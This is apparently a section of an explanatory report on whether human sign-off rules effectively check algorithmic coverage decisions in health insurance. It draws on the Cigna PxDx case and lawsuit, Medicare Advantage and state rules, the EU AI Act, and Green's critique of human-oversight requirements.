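The closest real-world evidence comes from Headway, a US company with a large network of mental health providers. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten therapists who audit notes from patients' first appointments against a 13-item checklist. It compared 9,711 notes audited before Headway introduced recommendations from Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, with 2,677 audited afterward.

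The average pass rate rose by about 2 percent, but individual changes ranged from a 35 percent fall to a 35 percent rise. The largest rises and falls were on items where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90 percent of the time. The auditors may have deferred to the software, or it may have pointed out passages they used to miss. The researchers can't tell which, because nobody independently established the right answers. The audits also did not determine payment, and the auditors had no incentive to fail more notes.

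The experiments on doctors also leave out scarcity, because participants could give each patient the treatment they thought best without taking it from anyone else. Doctors who reviewed referrals under the US cost score made real rationing decisions, but nobody randomly assigned them right and wrong scores. The Penn cancer trials randomized which clinics received prompts, but did not randomly assign clinicians correct or mistaken predictions.

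An insurer could run the missing experiment on closed files, without affecting any patient. Independent clinicians would first agree on which requests met the coverage rules. The insurer would then give each file a right or wrong recommendation at random and mix the files into its reviewers' normal work, under their usual deadlines and pay. It would count how many wrong denials and wrong approvals the reviewers accepted. About 100 wrong denials and 100 wrong approvals would be enough to estimate the reviewers' overall catch rate for each to within roughly 10 percentage points.

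## Laws that require a clinician to decide

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours in total, whereas spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the same two months.

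Many states already required an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejected it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software compared each bill with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis and marked the mismatches for denial. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, but former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

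Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system dealt mainly with tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars each. Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost about as much, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims without review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system. It estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost $3.6 million, so a law requiring doctors to read each file before a denial might have led Cigna to keep paying for the test.

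Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

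Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It said nobody goes without care because of the review, which takes place after treatment. In a later statement, it said that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). It also denied in court that PxDx is an algorithm (Cigna, 2025).

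That denial could matter under a law that covers only artificial intelligence, since PxDx seems to be little more than a lookup list. It would matter less under Medicare's guidance, which counts a series of if-then rules as an algorithm, or under California's newest law, which covers any "software tool."

Six policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise when it used PxDx because doctors approved the results. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button."

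The judge also let the plaintiffs proceed under an older California law, which allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that if doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

In this ruling, the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges generally must at that stage. Cigna had already shown that some were untrue by submitting a medical officer's statement that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their claims about the software. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again.

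By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs have until October 29 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and that arguments on that request continue until March 2027. The court's existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

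### Five approaches to human review

Lawmakers and regulators have since written several rules for software that influences care. The rules differ in who must decide, what that person must review, and whether anyone must check that the review works.

| Rule | Who must decide | What they must consider | Time and authority to disagree | Measuring whether review works | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
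| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other qualified professional must review each medical denial | The patient's history, clinical notes and doctor's recommendations | No minimum time | Yearly review of the plan's policies | Fines, a freeze on enrollment or loss of the contract |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | The patient's history and circumstances and the doctor's recommendation | No minimum time; software may not "supplant" a provider's decision | Periodic review of the software | Fines; willful violations by health plans are a crime |
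| US anti-discrimination rule on decision tools | Nobody in particular | The organization must look for tools that use traits such as race, sex or age | Not addressed | "Reasonable efforts," with no set test | Loss of federal funding; lawsuits |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | The clinician, if the software is to avoid regulation as a device | The basis for the recommendation | Urgency counts against an exemption | None for exempt software | Action against a developer that sells an unauthorized device |
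| EU AI Act | A trained person, who need not be a clinician | The system's output and its limitations | Authority to override, but no minimum time | The developer monitors the system in use | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for large companies |

None of the five requires an organization to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. A plan could meet every requirement in the first row without knowing whether its physicians catch 80 percent of wrong denials or 20 percent.

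### What Medicare Advantage plans may do with a prediction

CMS's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023) requires private Medicare plans, from January 2024, to decide what is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. Dobson, writing on the legal site JD Supra, quotes CMS's explanation that plans must do this "as opposed to using an algorithm" that ignores those circumstances.

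If a plan expects to refuse care on medical grounds, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* section requires "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" to review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer must have a current, unrestricted license and know Medicare's coverage criteria, but can be the plan's own employee.

CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) applies these rules to software. Plans can use software to help make decisions, but they remain responsible for the result. In one example, which closely resembles UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a plan may predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but the prediction "alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" coverage. The plan must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that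 level of care. If the patient appeals, the plan must prove that ending coverage was correct.

The guidance forbids plans from letting the projected date determine when payment stops, which is what the UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege happened. It doesn't forbid using the prediction to decide when to reassess a patient, even though each extra review is another chance for a wrong denial. The guidance doesn't require plans to count those errors.

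CMS also says that software can't change a plan's coverage criteria over time, because the plan must publish them. Publishing the criteria makes it easier to challenge a denial, since a reviewer or patient can read the standard the plan was supposed to apply. It doesn't help them tell whether the software summarized the medical record correctly.

### State laws and federal attempts to override them

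Under California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history, circumstances, and their doctor's recommendation. The state can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its performance and outcomes. The law doesn't require them to include the errors their doctors accepted, though they could do so.

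Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the laws that other states had passed by May 2026. Maryland and Nebraska bar insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on AI or an automated algorithm. An insurer could argue that a decision was not made solely by software if a doctor clicked once to approve it. Arizona's law is harder to satisfy that way because reviewers must "individually review" every prior authorization denial, and a medical director must use independent judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source." In March 2026 Indiana passed a bill that stops insurers from using automated systems to reduce payment on medical grounds unless a person reviews the patient's record.

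Arizona's wording would probably bar doctors from signing denials in batches of 50. It would be less effective against a doctor who opens each file, glances at an AI-written summary and agrees. A regulator would need evidence of what that doctor read, and for how long, to show that the doctor relied solely on the summary.

These laws don't protect everyone in the state. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans' coverage decisions. It also shields employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most US workers insured through their jobs. In the Cigna case, the judge found that federal benefits law did not override California's older rule on who may deny care, because that rule regulates insurance. The judge noted that Californians can no longer accept machine-made decisions in exchange for a lower premium.

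The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and five months later the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the laws on insurers as binding. California's older rule may be especially hard to challenge as an AI law because it only limits who can deny care and doesn't mention AI.

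### Federal rules on bias and medical software

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required hospitals and insurers covered by the ban to make "reasonable efforts" to identify decision tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule makes the organization responsible for the tool, whether or not a clinician notices a problem in an individual patient's case.

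The rule requires organizations to look for tools like the kidney equation that multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. The US cost score is a harder case because it did not use race, and its bias came from predicting cost. A hospital would still have to identify the score because it used age and sex, but it would miss the racial gap if it examined only those two inputs. The general ban on discrimination also covers such a score, but someone has to find the gap before the ban can be applied.

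FDA's rules apply to developers. The 2016 law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and the developer does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on them. FDA's January 2026 guidance covers whether clinicians *could* check a recommendation, but nobody has to show that they do. In the experiments on sepsis and diagnosis, explanations that gave clinicians more to check did little to help them resist bad advice.

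The same 2016 law also excludes some administrative software, including tools that analyze past claims "to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness." Cost scores and some tools for planning nursing-facility stays could fit that description. As a result, FDA may have no authority over a tool that helps decide how long an insurer pays for a patient's care, although it reviews software that estimates a man's risk from his prostate biopsy.

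### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons." Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

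This provision comes closest to requiring that reviewers be able to disagree with a system. A hospital that punished staff for overriding one would have trouble claiming that it had given them authority. But the Act sets no minimum time for a decision. With some exceptions, it requires two people to verify a match separately when an AI system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data. It has no equivalent requirement for refusing someone medical treatment.

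The Act's high-risk health uses include many AI medical devices, emergency patient triage, and systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. It also lists risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but does not clearly list a private insurer's decision to stop paying for a treatment. In Europe, the WISeR pilot would probably count as high-risk because its companies act for a public payer, but a private insurer's tool for the same job might not.

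The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties, and August 2, 2027, for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2, 2027, and the second to as late as August 2, 2028. Under the proposed dates, Article 14 would not yet bind any hospital or insurer in December 2026.

Europeans have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing." As in Maryland and Nebraska, the word "solely" creates a loophole. The EU's highest court narrowed that loophole in a December 2023 case about credit scores, ruling that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient who is refused treatment could make the same argument about a risk score that a clinician almost always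 follows.

### When a reviewer takes the time to disagree

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a reviewer who did check the files. She worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, deciding whether the company would pay for care. Nurses prepared the cases, and Day said their files sometimes had the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would otherwise almost certainly have led to a denial.

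Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on cases. Day said managers put her on a performance plan, told her to work faster and, in 2020, warned that she could lose her job. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. This is one former employee's account and doesn't show how other reviewers worked. But Day had the license, the medical records and the formal power to approve care, which is most of what the US rules require, and none of those rules would have protected the time she needed to use that power.

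A minimum review time per case would be simple to enforce, but some requests need 30 seconds and others an hour, and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Regulators could instead make insurers report the time spent on approvals and denials separately. A reviewer with a daily quota has a reason to choose whichever decision takes less time, so these figures could show whether the quota encourages approvals or denials.

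### The case that sign-off rules give false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them placed restrictions on decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

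Part of the problem is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green notes that judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Overrides can also make decisions worse. For example, US judges detained some defendants despite a recommendation, based on a risk score, to release them, and did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

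Green's larger objection is that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. Officials can approve a system they don't trust to decide alone because a person will have the last word, and they can blame that person if something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that only a ban on police facial recognition would prevent such harms, but that agencies should improve other flawed algorithms or stop using them, rather than rely on staff to correct their errors.

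Much of this evidence comes from criminal justice and from experiments with non-experts. Doctors in the mock intensive care ward did better, stopping most of the dangerous recommendations, and Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence shows that people can sometimes oversee algorithms well, but not reliably enough for a law to assume they will, as most of these laws do.

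### What a legal duty gives patients

The Cigna ruling suggests, in reply to Green, that a rule requiring a clinician to decide can be worth having even if clinicians miss many errors, because patients can enforce it. Without California's older law and the promise in their plans, the plaintiffs would have had little basis for challenging PxDx as a method and could only have argued about whether Cigna should have paid for each test. UnitedHealth's written promise that clinicians make decisions has likewise allowed the nH Predict lawsuit to continue.

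The duty also makes the company responsible. The plaintiffs sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the letters, although Green worries that human review shifts blame onto frontline staff. They want the court to stop Cigna from using PxDx to deny claims, a change that no individual reviewer could make. Because a doctor had to sign, Cigna kept monthly records of how many cases each doctor handled, which helped reporters reveal how little review took place.

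Patients can invoke the duty only if they find out that someone may have broken it. Randall Rentsch, one of the remaining plaintiffs, says he learned from ProPublica's article, five years after Cigna denied his claim, how the company used PxDx. Cigna says it sends a separate letter for every PxDx denial, and Rentsch received one that mentioned the system. But a patient can't tell from the software's name that the doctor may have spent only a second on the case.

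Courts will also find it easier to recognize a missing review than a poor one. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has plainly not considered each patient, but one who spends four minutes on each file has probably obeyed the law, even if they accept every wrong recommendation. This makes Green's criticism strongest where insurers follow the rules and the reply to it strongest where they don't.

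Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, and that the public get to review and approve the justification. The justification would include evidence that the planned human oversight works. An insurer could provide this evidence by testing how many wrong denials its physicians catch in closed cases. The requirement could supplement a clinician's duty to decide, so patients would keep their legal claims. It would delay both useful and harmful software, and insurers would have to repeat the test whenever a major update changed the kinds of mistakes their reviewers see.
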